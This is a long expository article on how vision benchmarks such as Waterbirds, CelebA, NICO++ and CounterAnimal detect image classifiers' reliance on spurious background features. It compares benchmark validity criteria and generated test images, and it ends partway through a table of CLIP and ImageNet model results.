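# How vision benchmarks miss reliance on spurious features, and what generated test images reveal

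## What a spurious feature is and how tests look for it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "mallard" or "ambulance". Developers train it by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of pictures not used in training. The best-known source of labelled pictures is ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

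A photograph usually shows more than the object its label names. In ImageNet, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also contain flowers, and most pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding it (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). A classifier can learn to answer "tench" when it detects the fisherman. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, most of the tench pictures show a fisherman too, so the classifier still scores well.

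The fisherman is a spurious feature, a property of an image that goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Papers define the term differently. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates the spurious correlation, which exists in the data, from the shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as part of the class. For testing, it is safer to separate the correlation from the model's reliance on it, because a particular model may ignore a strong correlation in the dataset, and an experiment is needed to find out whether it does. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, adds the practical requirement that the same attribute occur with more than one label. For example, a test needs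 some landbirds in front of water to distinguish a model that recognises waterbirds from one that recognises water.

A spurious feature can still be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but the relationship is stable enough to predict one from the other. Ducks do spend a lot of time on water, and people use context too, as Lynch and colleagues point out. Using context becomes a problem when a model gives it more weight than the object.

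### Waterbirds, worked through

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to classify each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection that includes an outline of each bird, then pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. Water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background and 5% on the other.

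Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups:

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

Sagawa and colleagues give the training total, 4,795, and the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically, lists all four sizes. (Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers but assign 3,498 to waterbirds on water, which cannot be right if only 56 waterbirds appear on land.)

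A rule that uses only the background, labeling an image "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It gets every image wrong in both minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

Standard training does little to discourage such a rule. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters θ that make the average error over all *n* training examples as small as possible:

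(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total. A model could get all of them wrong and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy reveals that loss by measuring accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the standard way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% on its worst group.

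The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background-only rule gets exactly half of the test images right. But Sagawa and colleagues weight their reported average by the group shares in the training set, and under that weighting the same rule would again score 95.0%. The network's 97.3% average is therefore only 2.3 points higher than the rule's score. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the background-only rule would produce.

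Worst-group accuracy also depends on the training settings, even in training described as standard, so a single figure for "the ERM model" on Waterbirds means little without them. The fully trained network labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but misclassified 40% of its worst group at test time. With other settings, Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% for an ERM-trained ResNet-50 on their version of Waterbirds, and *ExMap* reports 76.8%.

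A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it is tested on. In Waterbirds, the training and test sets contain the same kinds of picture in different proportions. A nuisance shift is a change that should not alter the label, such as falling snow or a cartoon style, whether or not it was correlated with the label in training. The two overlap when someone replaces the lake behind a duck with a forest, which keeps the label the same but breaks a correlation the model may have learned. If teapots and snow were unrelated in the training data, failing on a teapot photograph with added snow shows that the model is fragile, not that it relies on a spurious feature.

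### The other established tests

Sagawa and colleagues turned CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into a test of whether a model can classify hair as blond or dark, with gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Their model trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) still uses the test, measuring worst-group accuracy for models that match images with text and receive no training for the task.

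ImageNet-9 varies the background. To build it, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In a second, it comes from an image of a random class.

ImageNet-C changes the quality of the image but not the scene. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes the benchmark, which applies 15 computed corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity each. These corruptions are nuisance shifts, and none is tied to a particular class.

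Stylized-ImageNet varies texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the object's outline but destroys its texture. They used these images for both training and testing. A separate set of 1,280 images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

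*ObjectNet* varies background, object rotation and viewpoint at once. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions on how to pose each object and where to stand. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on the 50,000 photographs.

Each of these tests covers only the features its makers thought of, and some cover them narrowly. "Land" in Waterbirds means two kinds of forest, so a classifier that confuses deserts with beaches could pass. The metric matters as much as the images. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, and finds that spurious correlations benchmarks often rank different training methods first.

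### Collecting test images and specifying them

For most photographic test sets, researchers collect existing pictures, annotators record what each one shows, and the researchers group the pictures by those annotations. The photographs are real, but the researchers have little control over which combinations of features appear. For example, only 180 of the 19,962 images in the CelebA test set show blond men. With so few images, chance alone moves a worst-group score by several points; Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one such score. They could balance the groups in Waterbirds because they made those images themselves, but they note that they couldn't do this with CelebA. Researchers also can't compute accuracy by lighting unless someone has recorded the lighting in each photograph.

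To build a generated test set, researchers specify an object and a feature, produce images that should contain both, and then verify that they do. For the Spawrious dataset, Lynch and colleagues specified four dog breeds and six locations, put these into a sentence template with details such as fur colour and time of day, and gave the sentences to an image generator. A second model captioned each image, and the researchers kept only images whose captions contained the important keywords, such as "dog". Checking for that word catches images with no dog in them but would not catch an image of the wrong breed.

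Three techniques do most of the generating:

- **Text-to-image diffusion.** Developers train a network to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps, with a written description steering each step. Stable Diffusion, which Lynch and colleagues used, works this way.
- **Text-guided editing.** The same kind of network alters a picture according to a description and tries to leave the rest alone. Simply adding "in snow" to the description can rearrange the whole scene. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, therefore let the noise-removal process settle the layout first and switched on the snow only for the last 75% of the steps.
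- **3D rendering.** A graphics program places a digital model of an object in a virtual scene, where the researcher sets the camera and other variables exactly. Dünkel and colleagues name two drawbacks: weather such as snow is very hard to model, and every class needs its own 3D models.

Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 use none of the three, since they combine parts cut from photographs. ObjectNet does not fit the division either, because it consists of photographs taken with the pose and background specified in advance. The important distinction is between finding existing images and specifying what new ones should show, which people can also do with photographs, though this costs money.

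Verification deserves more attention than it usually gets, because generators make mistakes. Some generated images, called out-of-class images, no longer show the object their label names, so a classifier that doesn't predict the label hasn't made an error. A common remedy uses CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, to discard images that match their class name poorly. Dünkel and colleagues checked this filter against images that people had labelled. It removed 90% of the out-of-class images, but also 36% of the good ones. The good images it removed tended to be difficult, so the classifier they tested looked more robust than it was. Their own filter, which also compares each altered image with its unaltered version, removed 88% of the out-of-class images and 12% of the good ones.

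Pipelines that generate test images can keep producing new ones, but the released datasets are fixed. Spawrious consists of 152,064 images, and CNS-Bench of 192,168, with 14 nuisance shifts at five levels of severity plus the unaltered pictures. Developers can tune their models to a fixed set of generated images as easily as to a fixed set of photographs. Dünkel and colleagues also published the components that produce the shifts in CNS-Bench, so others can make new images at levels in between. But if they use a newer generator, the old and new scores no longer measure quite the same thing.

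### What it takes to show a blind spot

A blind spot is a failure that a model has and a given benchmark cannot register. A low score on a new test is weak evidence of one. To make the case, a researcher has to show four things about the same model:

1. It passes the old test.
2. It fails the new one.
3. It fails because of the feature in question.
4. It also fails on photographs that have this feature.

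A claim that a model passes a benchmark has to name the metric. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained passes Waterbirds on average accuracy but fails on worst-group accuracy, so the dataset can reveal the model's reliance on backgrounds even though the average hides it. Some newer models are better candidates for reliance that the dataset itself misses. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), which compares how different models encode images, dropped a planned measure that used the Waterbirds correlation after the image models it examined (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) did not seem to pick the correlation up. Waterbirds alone cannot show whether such models rely on no spurious features or on ones that the dataset does not vary.

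A low score on the new test has to be compared with a baseline, because classifiers lose accuracy on generated images even when the images show nothing unusual. Dünkel and colleagues generated plain pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, with no snow or change of style, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 labelled 68% of them correctly. After they adjusted the generator to imitate ImageNet more closely, accuracy rose to 74%. Suppose the same network scored 70% on snowy pictures. Without its score on the plain pictures, we couldn't tell whether snow had any effect. The 70% would be even less informative if the test's makers had kept only images that the network gets wrong, because that selection would determine the result in advance.

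Attributing the failure to the feature is harder, because editing the feature can change other parts of the image too. On ImageNet-9, one ImageNet-trained network that Xiao and colleagues tested scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and 76.3% when the backgrounds came from random classes. So about 14 points of the 20-point drop came with the cutting, the pasting and the loss of the object's own surroundings, and only 6 with the background's class. Across the ImageNet-trained networks, the drop from same-class to random-class backgrounds was 6 to 14 points.

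Another way to test for reliance on a spurious feature is to remove it. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ERM model that had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. The model could recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds had caused many of its errors. The test gives direct evidence of this, but it requires an outline of every bird.

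Photographs have this problem too. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, pointed out that many ObjectNet pictures contain several objects, while the original evaluation ran the classifiers on whole scenes. Isolating the objects recovered about 10 to 15 points of the reported loss in accuracy. A later analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), recovered at most 30 points and still found a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet. ObjectNet is a hard test by either estimate, but a good share of the original 40 to 45 point loss came from clutter, which is not one of the three things the dataset was designed to vary.

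Generated images bring confounds of their own. In *CNS-Bench*, many classifiers fail abruptly once the cartoon style reaches a certain strength. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that one reason is ImageNet's "comic book" class, since a cartoon of a dog arguably belongs in it. They also concede that failures on their images cannot always be attributed to the intended shift, because the models behind the generator learned correlations from their own training data, so adding snow, for example, may also change something else in the image.

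A classifier could fail on a generated image because of some trace of the generator that no camera produces, and that failure would have no bearing on its use in the world. The obvious check is to test whether accuracy also falls on photographs with the same feature, although the result can be hard to interpret. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a collection that labels individual weather conditions, and tested it on their generated weather and on OOD-CV's real weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% under mild weather and began to drop as the weather got heavier. Accuracy on the photographs was lower than at any of the generated levels. They suspect that the weather photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise. If they are right, the photographs exaggerate the effect of weather; otherwise, the generated images understate it.

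## Comparing the established benchmarks with one another

Someone who wants a classifier that depends less on backgrounds can choose from about twenty training methods. People usually pick the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a benchmark such as Waterbirds. That only makes sense if the same method would also do best on a different benchmark, and Bell and colleagues found that it often doesn't.

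Bell and colleagues started from scores published in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That paper introduced SubpopBench, a library that runs many training methods on the same 12 datasets: six of photographs, three of chest X-rays and three of text. For each method on each dataset, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of training settings, kept the best one and repeated it with three random seeds. Bell and colleagues count 22 methods, but the tables they took the scores from list 19, including standard training.

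### Waterbirds and NICO++

Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies for every pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks favoured the same methods, the correlation would be close to 1. Waterbirds correlated only mildly with CelebA and negatively with NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of animal, plant and object in six contexts, such as grass, rock and dim light.

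Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, was the best method on Waterbirds, with a score of 91.0%. It trains a network in the standard way, then retrains only the final layer on data balanced across groups. On NICO++, DFR scored 23.7%, second worst of all the methods and 14 points below standard training.

Bell and colleagues rule out saturation as an explanation. When every method scores near 100%, the differences between them are mostly chance, so the ranking means little. But the average scores were well below that, at 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, and scores varied by similar amounts on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points).

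But chance can also reorder methods whose scores are well below the ceiling. Across the 19 published pairs of scores, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few methods. Without DFR it becomes +0.18. Worst-group accuracy is also noisier on NICO++, where it is the lowest of about 350 group accuracies, each measured on about 50 images. On Waterbirds it is the lowest of four, each measured on at least 642 test images. The published scores show that a good result on Waterbirds does not predict a good one on NICO++, but they do not show that it predicts a bad one.

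There was also little reason to expect agreement. When Yang and colleagues adapted NICO++, they removed from the training set every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 images, so the test set includes combinations the model has never seen. They treat this as a different problem from spurious correlation and don't list NICO++ among the datasets with spurious correlations. In their experiments, rebalancing the final layer helped on datasets with spurious correlations or unequal classes, but not on datasets with unseen combinations.

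The group labels matter as well. The scores above come from runs in which the methods could use them. When Yang and colleagues withheld the labels, so that DFR could balance its data only by class, it came first on both benchmarks, with 89.0% and 38.0%. (Its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the variation between runs.)

### Three criteria and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues then asked which benchmarks are worth trusting, and proposed three criteria:

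1. Standard training must fail, meaning that it does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of a standard model's accuracy across groups.
2. The benchmark must tell methods apart. The measure here is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) partly motivated the first criterion. It compared methods for handling unfamiliar kinds of data on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented standard training matched the state of the art on all of them. If standard training does as well as any other method on a dataset, the dataset can't be used to show that a correction method works.

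The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of their difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, and estimate this with a statistic they call K. They train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. They take the test group with the worst accuracy and compare how probable the two models consider its correct labels:

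K = ln [ P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, standard model) ]

Suppose the worst group were a single picture of a duck in a forest. If the reweighted model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.6 and the standard model gives it 0.2, then K = ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A K of zero means reweighting made no difference to the group, and a negative K means it made the result worse.

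With many images, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so K should grow with the size of the group. The printed formula doesn't correct for this, but the reported values all lie between −0.5 and 2.4, so they look like averages per image. If so, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means reweighting makes the right answer about 3.7 times as probable for a typical image in the worst group.

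Yang and colleagues measured spurious correlation by mutual information, which captures only how strongly the label and the attribute are associated in the data. K also depends on how easily the network can learn each of them. To show the difference, Bell and colleagues built a dataset called Animals vs. Plants, in which the attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. Its groups are the same size as those in Waterbirds, so the mutual information is identical. But a simple classifier could not tell the continents apart better than chance, so a network can make little use of the attribute, and K is only 0.22.

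They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with city streets and farmland as the backgrounds. It should behave like the original, and its K is also 1.32. K fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

Bell and colleagues applied the third criterion to each benchmark by plotting its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K between the two. The correlation should fall as the difference grows, and the benchmark's agreement score is the steepness of that fall.

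### Which benchmarks meet the criteria

These are the main results for images. The two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Agreement score | Best method and its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA, 86.98% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | ReWeight, 90.50% |
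| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR, 87.78% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | CBLoss, 75.08% |
| ColoredMNIST (coloured digits) | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA, 71.09% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | ReSample, 80.00% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT, 78.22% |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | GroupDRO, 91.75% |

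Waterbirds and CelebA do well on all three criteria, though Bell and colleagues think nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because it ties hair colour to a binary gender that annotators assigned from appearance. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so spurious correlation is not the main source of its difficulty.

ImageNetBG, SubpopBench's adaptation of ImageNet-9, meets none of the criteria, but this result does not apply to the original dataset. The adaptation drops the original's comparison between backgrounds and has no background labels, so the methods use the nine classes as groups, and "worst group" means worst class. Even so, the spread of 0.65 points is puzzling. In the tables of Yang and colleagues, standard training averages 88.4% over the classes and 81.0% on the worst one, which implies a spread of at least 2.6 points.

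The criteria have no stated cutoffs. Animals vs. Plants passes the second criterion with a spread of 2.96 points across methods, while ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16. The agreement scores come from lines fitted to at most ten points. Including both Waterbirds and Citybirds probably raises their scores, since they are near-copies of each other with exactly the same K.

CheXpert suggests that K can be large even without a spurious feature. Its groups combine the patient's race and gender with whether the X-ray shows any abnormality. Yang and colleagues found almost no association between those attributes and the label, yet K is slightly higher than for Waterbirds. This is probably because one label covers about 90% of the images, and reweighting by group also evens out the labels. For an X-ray that gives the models no information, the standard model would give the rarer label a probability of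 about 0.1 and the reweighted model about 0.5, so K would be ln 5, or about 1.6.

The same effect may inflate K for CelebA, where only about 15% of the images are labeled "blond". K is nearly twice as high for CelebA as for Waterbirds, although the label and attribute are much less strongly correlated in CelebA.

LISA, which trains on blends of images, has the highest Waterbirds score in this table, at 87.0%. In the published tables, DFR came first with 91.0% and LISA second with 88.7%. Bell and colleagues retrained the models for the table above, and DFR's score must have fallen by at least four points. Yang and colleagues had chosen each method's settings by its score on the test set, to find the best it could do, while Bell and colleagues chose them on separate validation images. That may explain the change, though they don't discuss it.

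The ranking on NICO++ changed even more. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images the model already classifies well, came first in the new run with 37.8%. In the published tables it had scored 36.7% and tied for fourth from the bottom. Its score hardly changed, but the methods that had been ahead of it scored lower. If the ranking on NICO++ changes this much when researchers repeat the experiment, its disagreement with Waterbirds means less than it seemed to.

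Yang and colleagues also measured how much the selection rule matters. Stopping training at the highest average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.2 points on Waterbirds and 18.6 on CelebA, compared with choosing on the test set. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered it by 0.8 and 5.0 points. On both datasets, the reduction under the first rule was larger than the standard deviation between methods in the table above.

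### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best there. They tested this on seven benchmarks and Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region. Each of the eight took a turn as the new dataset. They compared the result with two simpler rules. Choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks always leads to GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which gives more weight to groups with larger errors. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks always leads to ReSample, which evens out how often the groups appear in training.

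| "New" dataset | Closest benchmark and its best method | Worst-group accuracy | With GroupDRO | With ReSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.41 | 87.22 | 85.37 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds, ReWeight | 73.95 | 71.82 | 74.21 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52 | 89.46 | 88.16 |
| ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09 | 70.83 | 70.99 |
| MetaShift | ColoredMNIST, LISA | 72.31 | 75.90 | 80.00 |
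| NICO++ | MetaShift, ReSample | 35.56 | 33.33 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds, ReWeight | 86.68 | 84.79 | 85.57 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++, Focal | 59.25 | 58.65 | 58.81 |

The closest-benchmark rule gave the best result in five of the eight cases, counting a tie on NICO++. In the other four, it beat the better of the two simpler rules, always using ReSample or always using GroupDRO, by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The largest gain was on Waterbirds, whose closest benchmark is its own near-copy. On MetaShift, the rule scored 7.7 points below ReSample. The closest valid benchmark there was ColoredMNIST, whose K of 0.80 is not very close to MetaShift's 0.18. Averaged over all eight datasets, always using ReSample gives 72.3%, the closest-benchmark rule 71.8% and always using GroupDRO 71.5%. These results support leaving out the invalid benchmarks, but they are weak evidence for choosing by K.

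### From training methods to finished models

Calculating K requires group labels, so researchers can't calculate it for spurious features they haven't thought of, and those are the features most likely to cause blind spots. K also depends on the base model. Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text, and don't compare values between the two. For a given network, K is fairly stable. When they changed the learning rate or the batch size, the new values correlated with the old ones at more than 0.9.

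Two benchmarks can agree without either matching the conditions in which people will use a model. For example, Waterbirds and Citybirds could rank every method identically because both consist of birds pasted onto scenes, but that would be no evidence of how the methods would rank on photos from a wildlife camera.

The comparison also ranks training methods, but a method's high rank doesn't show that a particular model trained with it is reliable. The network a developer starts from can matter more than the method. Yang and colleagues used standard training on Waterbirds for two copies of a vision transformer, another type of image network. The copy first trained on ImageNet reached 51.2% worst-group accuracy, and the copy first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures reached 82.7%. That difference of 31.5 points is larger than DFR's 22-point advantage over standard training on the ResNet-50.

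Even a real gain in worst-group accuracy can come with a drop in precision, the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. In the published tables, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 62.6% to 90.4%, but the lower of the two labels' precision scores fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. On Waterbirds, both measures rose.

Waterbirds tests something different in models that never train on it. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious features in models that take images and text, points out that Waterbirds was meant to teach a model the wrong rule and then test it on images where that rule fails. A model that hasn't had that training may fail because the pasted pictures look strange. CounterAnimal avoids pasting by using photographs of animals, grouped by background.

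### Re-examinations from 2025 and 2026

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) test whether benchmarks contain shifts that make relying on spurious features lower a model's accuracy. They plot each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. If spurious features help on the familiar data and hurt on the shifted data, the points should not form a rising line, but on most of the leading benchmarks they do. The researchers conclude that most of these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features, and that standard training's strong results on them are not evidence that it is robust.

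This demand is stricter than Bell and colleagues' first criterion. A benchmark could meet that criterion because standard training does badly on a group that is merely harder, such as one with blurred pictures. A better model would then do better on both kinds of data, and the points would still form a rising line. As a remedy, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual correlations.

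In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of images where the rising line breaks down, and found subsets whose images had something recognisable in common. A benchmark that looks unsuitable as a whole can therefore still contain a usable test. But a search for images that break the pattern will tend to find some, so a subset is a usable test only if its images share a feature that could mislead a model.

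*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the conflicting rankings. In Waterbirds, CelebA and ColoredMNIST, the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot between training and test, which suits methods that use group labels. Collections like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's have subtler and more complicated shifts, which those methods handle less well. The paper's ColoredMNIST experiment also shows that how clearly a benchmark separates methods depends on how many training images it has. With 500 training images, standard training scored 69.0% and the better of two correction methods scored 74.5%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 91.5%.

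Those scores can't come from the most common version of ColoredMNIST, in which a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. If the test labels include the same errors, even a model that reads every digit correctly scores about 75%, and the 71.09% that Bell and colleagues report for LISA is close to that ceiling. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes this problem and reports mislabelled images in Waterbirds too. Such errors matter most in small groups. If five of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land had the wrong label, a method that gives this group 62 times the usual weight would give those five errors the same weight.

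The group labels that these methods need are often missing in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-tested five correction methods, including GroupDRO and DFR, using little data and validation images that also contained the spurious correlation. The validation sets had too few minority images to choose a method's settings reliably. Four of the methods needed group labels, and an automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the minority groups were very small. The fifth method, which Bender had helped to develop, was the most consistent. It adds altered copies of training images to break the correlation.

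## Photographs grouped by the background a model relies on

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one spurious feature, which researchers chose before testing any model. Another approach is to collect photographs, record the background in each one, and compare a model's accuracy across backgrounds to find which ones affect it. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this for CLIP because they suspected that the usual tests overstated its robustness.

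CLIP models have a reputation for robustness largely because they lose less accuracy than ImageNet-trained models on variants of ImageNet. These test sets keep ImageNet's class names but use different pictures, such as sketches or objects in odd poses. Wang and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the comparison. First, the variants mostly target the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. CLIP models learn from captioned web pictures, where different features may go with each label, so a test of ImageNet's shortcuts could miss CLIP's. Second, the web collections are so large that they may already contain some of the test pictures.

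### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built their own test set, CounterAnimal, in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wildlife, for animals on ImageNet's class list, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs with the wrong animal, damaged pixels, several kinds of object, or an animal that was mostly hidden or took up little of the picture.
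3. They gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as water, snow, grass, sky or human (usually a hand holding the animal), and dropped the ones that were hard to label.
4. They ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes where its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

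The last step used a ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer that cuts each picture into squares 32 pixels wide. It was trained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned web pictures. The model classified each photograph by comparing it with 1,000 sentences of the form "A photo of ...", one for each ImageNet class. The finished dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

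The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. It recognised 68.9% of water snakes in water and 1.2% on the ground, a gap of 68 points. The gap for the least affected class was 10 points.

If these gaps come from spurious correlations, the easy backgrounds should be more common in CLIP's training data. Wang and colleagues checked this by searching LAION-5B, a larger web collection, for each animal and counting the backgrounds in the 100 most relevant pictures. They counted 17 ice bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table, although many of the counts are very small. Arctic foxes are an exception, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass, yet the model did 41 points better on snow.

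### CLIP models and ImageNet models

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over classes, for some of the models Wang and colleagues tested. The last column comes from CounterAnimal-I, a second version of the dataset, for which they used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the groups.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the CounterAnimal groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
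| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 (chose the CounterAnimal-I groups) | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
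| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

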